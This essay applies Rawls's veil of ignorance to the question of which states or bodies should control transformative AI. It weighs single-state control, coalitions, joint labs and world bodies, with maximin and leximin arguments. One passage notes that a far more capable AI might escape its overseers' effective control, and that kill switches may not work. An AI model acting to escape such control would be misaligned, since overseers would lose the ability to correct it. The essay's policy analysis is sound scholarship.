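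American companies build the most capable systems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. (Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but this probably would not make a Briton an insider.) CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

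The gap looks much smaller on some measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. These figures don't necessarily contradict the estimates in months, because a few percent on a test can represent several months of progress.

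The newest figures suggest the gap has widened again. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of this difference comes from a change in how the index works. The article estimates that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their models on the outputs of American ones.

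Rankings can also change quickly. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. China also has many more strong developers than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American "frontier champions" against dozens of Chinese companies, so one company's failure is less likely to take China out of the race.

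Whether a seven-month lead is enough for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind has half the leader's capability. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month and the follower stayed seven months behind, the leader would have 2⁷, or 128, times the follower's capability. A lead that looks harmless today could therefore become overwhelming without getting any longer. But 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration might fizzle out quickly and allow laggards to catch up.

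There seems to be no well-founded estimate of how likely a decisive lead is. 80,000 Hours calls it "decently likely" that feedback loops in AI development will give some developers a big lead, but that is not an estimate of the probability of world domination. Experts also disagree widely about the risk of a catastrophe, including human extinction. Even their forecasts of ordinary progress depend on the wording of the question. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human *tasks* by 2047, but all human *occupations* only by 2116. So even behind a thin veil, the parties have very unreliable probabilities for some of the things that matter most.

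The parties could learn a little about how a country leading in AI might treat outsiders. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the American curbs have left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity. So a leader is already willing to slow a rival down even when this does some harm to third countries. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is good for a Nigerian start-up but weak evidence of how China would behave if it led. A company that is behind can win users by giving its models away, and it might well stop once it was ahead.

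The parties should also know how many people have a government that answers to them. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people, nearly three quarters of humanity, live in countries without free and fair elections. So for most parties, giving their government a seat under shared control would not give them a vote. Shared control could still protect them from a foreign power, but it would do less to protect them from their own rulers.

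### If the parties don't know their generation

Rawls's parties know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and nothing the parties agree on can change that, so they would do best for themselves by saving nothing. The difference principle doesn't solve this problem. The poorest generation is probably an early one, and later generations can't send anything back to it, so giving that generation priority would rule out the saving that makes everyone after it richer.

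In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested thinking of the parties as heads of families who care about their nearest descendants. Jane English and others criticised this assumption, and in the revised edition the parties instead assume that all earlier generations followed whatever principle the parties themselves choose. Under the resulting "just savings principle", each generation saves at the rate it could rationally expect earlier generations to have saved for it.

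Caution about AI could be treated as a form of saving. A generation that delays a dangerous system gives up medicines and income, while much of the benefit of the delay goes to later generations. The parties would then ask how much caution they would want from the generation before them. The analogy is imperfect because each generation makes its own contribution to savings, whereas one generation might permanently settle who controls AI. 80,000 Hours expects people with extreme power to use their AI advantage to entrench themselves. If so, later generations would inherit the arrangement with no chance to correct it.

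Hiding the parties' generation also changes their odds of being Chinese or American. *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, which uses United Nations data, projects that China will shrink from 1,413 million people to 633 million by 2100, while the United States will grow from 349 million to 421 million. The Pew Charitable Trusts give a world total of 10.2 billion for that year. Someone alive in 2100 would have about a 6 percent chance of being Chinese and a 4 percent chance of being American, so most of the apparent advantage of a Chinese lead disappears.

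More importantly, evidence about the leader's behaviour goes out of date. Even if the parties had excellent reasons to trust the government that first controlled transformative AI, they would know very little about who would run that government in 2100. A party who might be born then has good reason to prefer a right to remove bad rulers over promises made by good rulers. This counts against unipolar control, but shared control could also go wrong if its founding members wrote rules that their successors could not change.

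A short forum post, *Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants?*, points out that people who care about their distant descendants are already behind a kind of veil, because they know almost nothing about who those descendants will be or how they will live. Nationality is also uncertain, since an American's distant descendants may not be American.

### People who may never exist

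The choice of who controls AI would also affect who exists later. Whether a particular person exists depends on when their parents met and conceived them. Control of AI would affect wars, jobs and migration, so after a few generations different people would exist under different arrangements. A woman born in Lagos in 2090 under unipolar control would probably never have existed under shared control, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that unipolar control made her worse off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this general difficulty the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

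This makes it unclear whom the parties represent. If they represent only people who will exist whatever the parties choose, almost no one in later generations is represented. If they represent everyone who could exist, most of them represent people who will never be born, and parties who maximize expected utility have a reason to choose whichever arrangement produces the most people, even if those people live badly. Maximin would not help the parties choose if never being born counted as the worst outcome, because every arrangement leaves some possible people unborn.

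The parties could instead represent whoever comes to exist under the arrangement they choose, but this can have the odd result that they prefer humanity to end. Suppose that the 8 billion people alive today have lives worth 50 on some scale, and that 92 billion later people would have lives worth 45, which is still good. The average over everyone is 45.4. If the present generation were the last, and its members were no worse off for it, the average would be 50. Parties who expected to be a random one of the people who exist would choose the higher average, even though the later people would have been glad to live.

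For the question of control, it is probably best to treat the parties as trustees for everyone alive now and for whoever is born later. A trustee can look after the interests of whoever is born in Lagos in 2090, just as a city can build safe schools for children not yet conceived. But trustees in this role can't say how bad it would be if nobody were born at all. For that, they would need a view about the value of humanity's survival, and hiding their identities doesn't give them one.

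## The arrangements of control and what is at stake in them

The labels "unipolar" and "shared" each cover very different arrangements. Control is unipolar whether the state that holds it promises other countries a share of the profits from AI or promises them nothing. A coalition of nine rich democracies would share control among its members, but a Nigerian might not notice much difference between the coalition and a single state. The parties need a longer list of options and some idea of what they want from an arrangement.

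### What the parties want from an arrangement

A trustee for an unknown person would presumably care about:

- survival, since a catastrophe could kill everyone the parties represent;
- basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest;
- a material share of what AI produces;
- a say in the main decisions;
- security against arbitrary power, so that nobody is in a position to do as they like with the person's life.

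Most of this comes from Rawls, but survival and security against arbitrary power are additions. Rawls had no need to list survival because he took society's continued existence for granted. Security against arbitrary power comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a separate good.

An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. A cautious state that ruled alone might be the best protection against extinction but give most people no say. Survival has priority because people must be alive to benefit from a vote, but a small reduction in risk isn't necessarily worth a large loss of liberty. People have often risked their lives to remove a dictator, and the parties know this general fact.

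### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can veto | What outsiders can enforce | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state without binding limits | Its government, or a few people inside it | Nobody outside it | Nothing | The state abuses its power, or makes a mistake that nobody can stop |
| One state bound by guarantees | The same state, within limits | Outsiders, on the guaranteed points | The guarantees, while outsiders still have the means | The state breaks its word once it is safe to do so |
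| A coalition of democracies | The members, by weighted vote | The largest member, or several smaller ones together | Very little beyond what the members choose to honour | The largest member takes over, or the members exploit everyone else |
| A joint project of rival powers | Both governments | Either government | Nothing | One side cheats, or the two divide the world between them |
| A body answerable to all states or persons | An assembly or council | Depends on the voting rule | Their votes and the body's charter | Deadlock, or a tyranny that nobody can leave |
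| Several independent powers in balance | Each power for itself | Nobody | Whatever they can get by threatening to change sides | A reckless race, a war, or one power pulling ahead |

In the balance of powers in the last row, no one has the final say or needs anyone else's agreement, so the arrangement is neither unipolar nor shared control. It is the closest of the six arrangements to the present world.

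### One state, and what could bind it

Control by a single government has some practical advantages. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives two main drawbacks of adding more governments. Bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent handling of dangerous systems, and security would be weaker because more people would have access to secrets. These drawbacks affect outsiders too. But if a single government is wrong about whether a system is safe, no other country can make it stop.

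The state could offer outsiders guarantees, most obviously a promise to share the benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are sceptical because similar promises have a poor record. Poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those for fighting pandemics. The United Nations called for the exploration of outer space to benefit all humankind, but most countries still depend on a few space powers. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that sharing AI could likewise deepen dependence. If Bolivia's hospitals ran on a model in another country's data centres, Bolivians would get better medicine, but the other country could use that dependence to put pressure on Bolivia.

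A stronger guarantee would give outsiders some physical control. Forethought proposes putting "kill switches" in data centres, encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and dividing them among several countries. The aim is to stop the United States from taking over a joint project, but a state running its own project could in principle offer outsiders the same protection.

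A kill switch might not work, however. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal power to override a decision is not enough without the practical capacity to use it. A Bolivian official with a switch would have to recognise that something was going wrong, perhaps in a system that no human fully understands, and be willing to press the switch and face retaliation. The controlling state could also build new data centres without switches. An unreliable guarantee is still worth something to the parties, but less than its wording suggests.

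Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model relies on property law instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under the regulation of a host government, probably the American one, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host would commit not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom argues that property rights are older and better tested than any institution designed for AGI. Powerful people in many countries would also own shares and therefore have a personal interest in defending those rights. Other governments could regulate the company's products on their own territory and, as a last resort, seize any of its data centres there.

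Bostrom compares global share ownership with ownership by the American state, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and the other 95.8 percent of humanity had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but less so.

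This comparison is less helpful to a party who might turn out to be poor. A Nigerian with no savings owns nothing under either model, so the improvement in the Gini coefficient comes entirely from changes among people who own more than she does. She might gain indirectly if her government taxed the profits or bought shares on her behalf. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and asks whether they would have any more under the realistic alternatives.

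Open investment also spreads profits more widely than it spreads control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, while key parties hold founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. The host government could still halt development or restrict sales abroad. If there is only one company, the model is therefore closest to control by one state bound by guarantees that mainly protect investors.

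### A coalition of democracies

In a January 2026 note, Forethought argues that the chance of the first AGI project becoming a world government is a reason for the project to belong to several governments, so that the others can resist if one of them becomes authoritarian. Forethought leaves open whether other considerations outweigh this reason.

One reason to include only democracies in the coalition is that the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy. Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity would come from moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people. That step multiplies the number of people with a voice by at least a hundred million, while extending the coalition to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

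This may be a good way to measure the variety of moral views that shape the long-term future, as Forethought intends, but it is a bad way to measure the parties' chances. The nine founding members in Forethought's draft treaty (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) have roughly 9 percent of the world's population. A party would have about a 91 percent chance of living somewhere else, and describing the excluded people as only one order of magnitude would not reduce that risk.

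Forethought's other argument for leaving countries out comes from a survey. Across 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a reason to worry about a global vote. But 31 percent is also a lot of people, and someone in Lagos who strongly opposes military rule might reasonably ask why she should have no say because of her neighbours' opinions.

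The coalition would weight its members' votes, because giving each country an equal vote would give the citizens of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as Americans. The weights would also be fixed, because after AGI a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or artificial wombs. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take over. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become badly out of proportion to population.

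The draft treaty gives the United States 52 percent of the equity, which determines the votes, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent is for countries "in good standing", and other members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values the AI should follow and when to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these but couldn't pass one alone. Control of Forethought's project would therefore be close to unipolar for everyday decisions and shared for major ones.

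Countries that stay out could be in good standing if they didn't attack the members or train large models without permission. They would get limited access to the AI, trade in AI products, a commitment to respect their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 percent of equity reserved for them. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, Bolivia would receive about 0.03 percent of the equity and Nigeria about 0.17 percent. In an economy many times the size of today's, even these shares could be worth a great deal of money.

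One weakness of offering benefits to non-members in good standing is that the members decide who qualifies. Forethought also supports these benefits mainly because they discourage outsiders from stealing the model, cutting corners on safety or attacking the project, though it adds that sharing is fairer. If the project became strong enough to ignore such threats, it would lose its main reason to share, and outsiders could no longer insist on the benefits.

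The charter would be temporary, with a final arrangement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Forethought takes this idea from Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to own the global satellite communications system. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat as evidence that countries can build a strategically important technology together. A temporary charter makes sense when nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence. But by the time members and outsiders negotiated the final version, members would have gained whatever advantage AGI gave them and outsiders would have lost any they had. Behind the veil, the parties would probably insist on settling in advance who could take part in the second negotiation and what would happen if it failed.

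### Rivals together and rivals apart

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the danger of a race between the two leading powers. Coming second could mean annihilation in a war, so the country that falls behind has a reason to attack before it is too late. Disarmament would give up too much, because AI also cures diseases and creates wealth. But a model is software, so the leader can copy it for its rival at almost no cost. The two sides would have trouble trusting each other, however, because each could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

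Goldstein and Salib propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one and giving the result enough money, chips and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. The merged laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model, so sharing the model alone would not keep the two powers level.

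By the same reasoning, the proposal is bad for everyone else. A Nigerian start-up could receive the model for free and still be unable to run it on a useful scale. The United States and China together have about 21 percent of the world's population, more than twice the founding coalition's share, but the proposal gives the other 79 percent no vote and no guarantee. It is designed to stop either superpower from dominating the other, but it would not stop the two from agreeing to dominate third countries, which would leave a Bolivian, for example, with no rival power to turn to.

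Outsiders have more room to bargain when the leading powers stay separate. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, a huge market for American technology companies, might be able to demand access to advanced models on its own terms. But they note that many smaller countries have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers under pressure from both sides, so it is easy to overstate this bargaining room.

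Dividing control among separate powers leaves them racing each other. Bostrom and colleagues expect competing developers to spend less on safety research and to be less willing to delay a system while they test ways of controlling it. A balance of power also lasts only as long as nobody gets too far ahead, so parties who choose it may in effect be choosing control by a single country, whichever one wins, a few years later.

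### Is a kind ruler still a problem?

Suppose one state controls transformative AI and treats everyone well. Bolivians get excellent medicine, run their own elections and can criticise anyone they like. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the state still dominates them, because it could interfere with their lives whenever it chose and they couldn't prevent it. The classic example is a slave who is never beaten, but only because his master happens to be kind.

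*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a person walking through a set of doors. The person is free only if the doors are open and there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" without much difficulty or penalty. Under Forethought's treaty, the members who rule on good standing would be such doorkeepers.

Pettit objects to power that the people subject to it don't control. A tax interferes with a citizen's life, but it does not dominate her if she and her fellow citizens can effectively contest and change the law. A republican could therefore accept a very strong authority over AI if the people subject to it had enough control over it.

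Critics such as Ian Carter deny that unused power is bad in this way. They hold that other people's power reduces your freedom to the extent that they are likely to use it, so Bolivians have lost almost no freedom if the kind state is almost certain to remain kind.

Republicans often reply that power changes behaviour even when nobody uses it. Bolivia's government might check with the controlling state before passing a law, and its newspapers might avoid certain subjects. But Carter's side can also count these as losses of freedom, because Bolivians are not free to both publish the article and keep the medicine if publishing would put the medicine at risk. To isolate Pettit's claim, we have to suppose that the state will certainly never interfere and that nobody worries about it or behaves differently because of it. The question is then whether a party would still give up 1 percent of their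 income to remove the state's power.

Some people would. Having a right to something gives a person a different status from receiving it as a favour, and Rawls's emphasis on self-respect gives the parties some reason to care about that difference. Still, Pettit's example probably appeals mostly because readers suspect the kindness won't last, and over several generations of rulers that suspicion would be well founded.

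In valuing unipolar control, the parties already account for domination as a risk of bad treatment when they estimate how likely the controlling state is to abuse outsiders. If domination is also a loss in itself, they should value an outsider's position less even when the state behaves perfectly, but without counting the risk of abuse twice.

Shared control doesn't automatically solve the problem, since Bolivia could have a seat on a world council and lose every vote. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises a more basic difficulty. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone, partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. But if an AI system is vastly more capable than the people who oversee it, the capability gap itself gives it power over them, and replacing officials or rewriting a charter won't close the gap. A vote on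 the controlling body is therefore worth much less to the parties if the body does not really control its AI.

### The fear of a world state

The most direct way to give everyone a say is a body answerable to all states or all people. Forethought thinks that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than the coalition it proposes and more likely to include China, but less feasible and prone to stalemate in the Security Council. It would also involve more concessions to authoritarian governments. If such a body had a decisive strategic advantage, it would be much like a world state, which many philosophers find frightening.

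The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes two versions of the objection. In one, a world government becomes an inescapable tyranny, and resistance leads to endless civil wars. In the other, it is so strong and pervasive that it makes different societies alike. Under a world state, people could no longer hope to escape a bad government by moving to another country.

Rawls took his fear of a world state from Kant, who wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, until a "soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy. Pogge, Pauline Kleingeld and Arthur Ripstein read this as a warning about conquest or colonialism. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* disagrees, because Kant thought that ordinary states had usually begun with violence too, so a violent beginning can't by itself explain why a world state would be despotic. If this is right,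 Kant's warning would also apply to a peaceful and democratic world body.

Kant expected a world government to become despotic and then collapse into anarchy, because it could not make its laws effective over such a large area. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could allow a regime to survive without support from elites or the public. A despotic world state with transformative AI might therefore last instead of collapsing.

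In reply to the general objection, Pogge argues that we now have far more evidence than Kant did. The United States and the European Union show that authority can be divided between higher and lower levels without losing stability or justice. They are good evidence about ordinary politics, but neither has had to divide control of a technology that could make one level of government invincible.

### The case for a single authority

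Bostrom and colleagues argue that too little central authority could be even worse. Their most extreme example is a technology, perhaps biological, that is cheap to build once invented and can destroy humanity. Persuading most countries to avoid it would not be enough, since a single exception could be fatal. They therefore want "conditional stabilization," which means that someone must be able to step in if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination.

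An invented example shows why the number of independent powers matters. If ten powers each have an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so within a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With only one power, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. A single power would have to be about ten times as dangerous as each of the ten to pose the same overall risk.

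This is a serious argument for parties who care about survival. It holds only if some technology is easy to build and very hard to defend against, and nobody knows whether one exists. It also doesn't show that the authority should be a single country. A world council could do the job if it acted in time, but it might be too slow in the very emergency that justified creating it.

Bostrom and colleagues also mention more limited forms of stabilisation, such as monitoring that detects and intercepts dangerous projects early. Similarly, Forethought's draft treaty would require members to have approval and oversight to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. An authority with only this task would be less frightening than one that also ran the economy and the police. But it would need the means to stop a powerful state that refused to obey, and it could misuse them.

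### Dispersing sovereignty

In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) proposed that no level of government should dominate the others. People would be citizens of their neighbourhood, town, province, state, region and the world, and each level would have authority over some matters. Today's states would lose power to the levels above and below them. Pogge expected this to make war and oppression less likely, reduce severe poverty, strengthen democracy and slow environmental damage.

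A world body might license the training of the most powerful AI models, while states decided how courts could use them and towns decided how their own schools could. A Bolivian would have a say at every level, and no level would have complete power over her.

Ulaş (2016) argues in *Doing things by halves* that schemes like Pogge's are less realistic than the world state they are meant to avoid. They could succeed only if most people already thought of themselves as citizens of the world, and such people might not object to a world state. Ulaş thinks philosophers weaken their ideals to suit today's public, which is the wrong audience for an ideal meant for the future. The parties behind the veil are not today's public, so they should judge dispersed sovereignty by how well it would work.

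Pogge's scheme requires that no level be dominant, but whoever holds a complete copy of a sufficiently powerful AI model might dominate the rest regardless of the constitution. Ulaş notes that members of the European Union keep their sovereignty because they can leave unilaterally. If a member of a joint AI project could leave with the model, it would become an independent power and another possible source of catastrophe.

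Dispersing authority over AI would require dividing the technology as well as the legal powers. In Forethought's proposal, no country has a complete copy of the model weights, and at least six of the nine founders have to agree before anyone can decrypt them. The parties could ask for the same design with more countries, including some chosen to represent people who will never build a frontier model. The division would have to come early, because a country that already had a complete copy could pretend to give it up and secretly keep it.

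## Choosing by the worst outcome

Parties who use maximin choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Behind a veil of ignorance, they know neither how the world will turn out nor who they will be in it.

De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, give an exact definition. Let d(i, a, s) be how well person i fares if the parties choose option a and the world turns out to be in state s. Someone who knows that they are person i values option a at the lowest d(i, a, s) in any state. A party behind the veil could be anyone, so they take the lowest figure across all the people too:

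value of a = min d(i, a, s), over every person i and every state s

They then choose the option with the highest value. De Coninck and Van De Putte's example has two people, two states and three options. The first number in each pair is how well person 1 does, and the second is how well person 2 does.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| b | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| c | 6, 0 | 0, 2 |

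Option c has the highest average, but in each state somebody gets 0, so a party who uses maximin rejects it. The lowest number in both a and b is 1, so maximin can't decide between them, although b has the higher average. Ties like this matter a great deal when human extinction is a possible outcome.

### The rule and the principle

Maximin is easy to confuse with the difference principle because both focus on the worst position. Maximin is a rule for making a choice under uncertainty. The difference principle is one of the principles Rawls says the parties would choose, and members of a society keep applying it to their institutions after the veil lifts. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974) calls the two "very different things" and defends the principle without relying on the rule.

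Maximin and the difference principle also define the worst-off differently. Under maximin, the worst-off person is whoever does worst in any possible outcome, however unusual. Under the difference principle, the worst-off are a whole class, such as unskilled workers, judged by how much its members can expect over their lives.

Suppose one state controls transformative AI and makes the world's poorest people richer than they would be under any other arrangement. This satisfies the difference principle as far as income goes. (Rawls also applies the principle to positions of authority and ranks it below the basic liberties, so he wouldn't judge the arrangement by income alone.) A party who uses maximin to compare arrangements would instead consider the worst thing this state could do to anyone.

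### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls didn't recommend maximin for everyday life. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road to collect a large cheque. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that Rawls agreed it is irrational to guard against the worst outcome regardless of how unlikely it is and what the precautions cost. Rawls thought the rule made sense only in special circumstances:

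1. The parties have no reliable basis for estimating how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin secures for them.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

The condition that the parties lack probabilities gets most of the attention, although Rawls later gave it only a minor role. With AI, the parties could know some relevant numbers, such as population shares, but they have no record of how states with a decisive strategic advantage behave over a century. Gustafsson argues that Rawls allowed the parties to use probabilities with an objective basis, and only stopped them from assuming, for lack of better information, that they are equally likely to be anyone. It is doubtful that anyone's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe has such a basis, so the condition seems to hold for the outcomes that matter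 most.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that whether to allow probabilities is a moral decision, not a technical one. Rawls excluded them to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone to represent an impersonal point of view. If Moehler is right, better forecasts about AI would not tell us whether the parties should make Harsanyi's assumption.

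The condition about gains is harder to satisfy. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls draws a curve in which a person's utility rises steeply with their primary goods up to the level the parties can guarantee themselves, then much more slowly. This is plausible if the guaranteed level is a free and reasonably comfortable life, since most people would lose more by falling into servitude than gain by becoming rich.

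But suppose that shared control guarantees a Nigerian farmer only her present income and a seat for her government. She might then miss out on clean water, a nearby doctor and a cure for the disease that will otherwise kill her child, and she clearly has a strong interest in these. The condition that she have little interest in further gains is much easier to satisfy if shared control also guarantees a share of the wealth from AI, so the parties have a reason to settle the minimum income and control together.

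Unipolar control without limits clearly has outcomes that people could not accept. The controlling state could take an outsider's land, ban her religion or kill her, and nobody could stop it.

However, the condition about unacceptable outcomes is met only if *all* the other options have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains why this was a problem for Rawls. Some rivals to his theory, which he called "mixed conceptions", protect basic liberties, provide some form of equal opportunity and guarantee a decent minimum income. Above that minimum, they might maximise average utility. The worst position under a mixed conception is acceptable, so maximin is not a rational way to choose between it and Rawls's principles. Rawls accepted this and used other arguments to defend the difference principle against mixed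 conceptions.

The mixed conception of AI control gives control to one state but binds it with guarantees. If the guarantees protected outsiders' liberties and gave them a decent income, outsiders could accept the arrangement, and maximin would give the parties no good reason to insist on shared control. They would have such a reason only if the guarantees might fail, for example because the state could build data centres without kill switches. Maximin therefore counts mainly against unchecked control by one state, and counts against guaranteed control only to the extent that the guarantees are unreliable.

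### Finding the worst-placed person

Rawls didn't apply this reasoning to AI, so the argument has to be reconstructed. His parties compare principles assuming that everyone will comply with them. Parties choosing who controls AI would therefore start with the worst treatment that each arrangement's rules allow.

If one state controls the AI without binding limits, the worst-placed person is anyone the government wants out of the way, such as a Bolivian living on top of a lithium deposit or a dissident in the state's own capital. The government is allowed to do anything to that person. If the state is bound by guarantees and keeps them, the worst-placed person is an outsider who has her liberties and a decent income but no vote.

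Under a coalition of democracies, the worst-off person lives in a country that the members don't consider in good standing. She gets no share of the benefits, and the members haven't committed to respecting her country's sovereignty. Under a joint project of two rival powers, she lives in any third country that both want to exploit. If several independent powers are in balance, she lives in a country where they fight their wars.

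Under a body answerable to all states, the worst-off person belongs to a minority that loses every vote. How badly off she could be depends on whether the body's charter contains rights that a majority can't remove. Her own government may also fail to represent her, since most people live in countries without free and fair elections.

The comparison leads to the following argument:

1. The parties don't know whether they will be the worst-placed person.
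2. Under unchecked unipolar control, nothing protects this person's life or liberty.
3. At least one other arrangement protects both, and gives her enough to live on.
4. The parties therefore reject unchecked unipolar control.

This is a strong argument if everyone follows the rules, but it doesn't always favour having more controllers. A joint project that promises third countries nothing fails the same test, and so does a world council that can do whatever a majority wants. A single state bound by reliable guarantees passes. A world body bound by the same guarantees does slightly better because the worst-placed person also has a vote, though that vote may be worth little.

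The parties might want AI to help the worst-off person, as well as not interfere with her. Under the strongest principle Gabriel thinks they might choose, AI would be "value-aligned" only if it benefited the world's worst-off people. By this standard, a system that doubled incomes in California but did nothing for the poorest people in Nigeria would not be aligned, however faithfully it obeyed its owners.

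Gabriel's standard is about who benefits, so a single ruler could meet it. A generous one might meet it sooner than a council whose members each want the benefits for their own citizens. The standard gives the parties a good reason to demand a share of the gains, but it adds little to the case against unipolar control.

The argument becomes much weaker when the parties allow for people breaking the rules. A single ruler could break its guarantees, but the majority on a world council could also abolish the minority's rights. Defenders of the council would say this is less likely, because many governments would have to abuse their power together. But maximin ignores how likely an outcome is, so a party who uses it can't count this in the council's favor.

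### When extinction is possible

Maximin gives no reason to prefer any of the arrangements if extinction is the worst outcome and could happen under all of them. A single ruler might release a dangerous system because no one could overrule the ruler, and a council might argue for so long that it failed to stop such a system.

The usual way to break such ties is *leximin*. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, you compare the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until two differ. In the earlier table, a party behind the veil could end up with 1, 1, 2 or 2 under option a and 1, 1, 2 or 3 under option b, so leximin favours b.

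The difference principle has a similar version, which helps the second-worst-off group if nothing more can be done for the worst-off. According to Gustafsson, Rawls accepted this version in 1971 but later claimed that the distinction didn't matter in practice. The corresponding distinction between the two rules of choice does matter for control of AI, because the parties couldn't reach a verdict without leximin.

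Because extinction is possible under every arrangement, parties using leximin compare the next-worst outcomes. If these are lasting oppression under unipolar control and a slow, quarrelsome council under shared control, the parties choose shared control, which seems to rescue the original argument.

Unfortunately, as Gustafsson notes, leximin is sensitive to how people divide up the possibilities. Here is an invented example:

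| What goes wrong | Result under a single ruler | Result under shared control |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler would make a fatal mistake | Extinction | Good lives for all |
| Rival states would start a nuclear war | Oppression | Extinction |
| Rival states would release an engineered virus | Oppression | Extinction |

Leximin's ranking can depend on how the parties describe the possibilities, even when the world is the same. If they treat war and the virus as a single possibility, "rival states destroy the world", each arrangement has one outcome with extinction. The other outcome is oppression under a single ruler and good lives under shared control, so leximin ranks shared control higher. If they list war and the virus separately, shared control has two outcomes with extinction and a single ruler has only one. The second-worst outcome is then extinction under shared control and oppression under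 a single ruler, so leximin ranks the single ruler higher.

Maximin doesn't have this problem, because listing the worst outcome twice doesn't make it any worse. Leximin comes close to counting the ways things can go wrong, which is awkward for parties who are supposed to choose without probabilities. De Coninck and Van De Putte, in *Original position arguments and social choice under ignorance*, found a related difficulty for the leximin version of the difference principle. They describe four plausible ways to make that principle precise when the state of the world is also unknown. An argument from the original position can support only one of them, and it seems to be the least attractive as a principle of justice.

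The parties also have to decide whether extinction is the worst outcome. Some people would rather die than live in permanent servitude. If the parties agree, the tie may disappear, and they will reject any arrangement that could lead to permanent servitude, even if it is safer in other ways.

Suppose the parties believe that a catastrophe is possible only under shared control, perhaps because a single ruler would certainly stop anyone from building a cheap weapon that could kill everyone, while a council might be too slow. Maximin then favours the single ruler, even if the council has only a one in a billion chance of failing and the ruler is almost certain to be cruel. If the parties instead believe that only a single ruler could cause a catastrophe, maximin favours shared control, however unlikely that catastrophe is.

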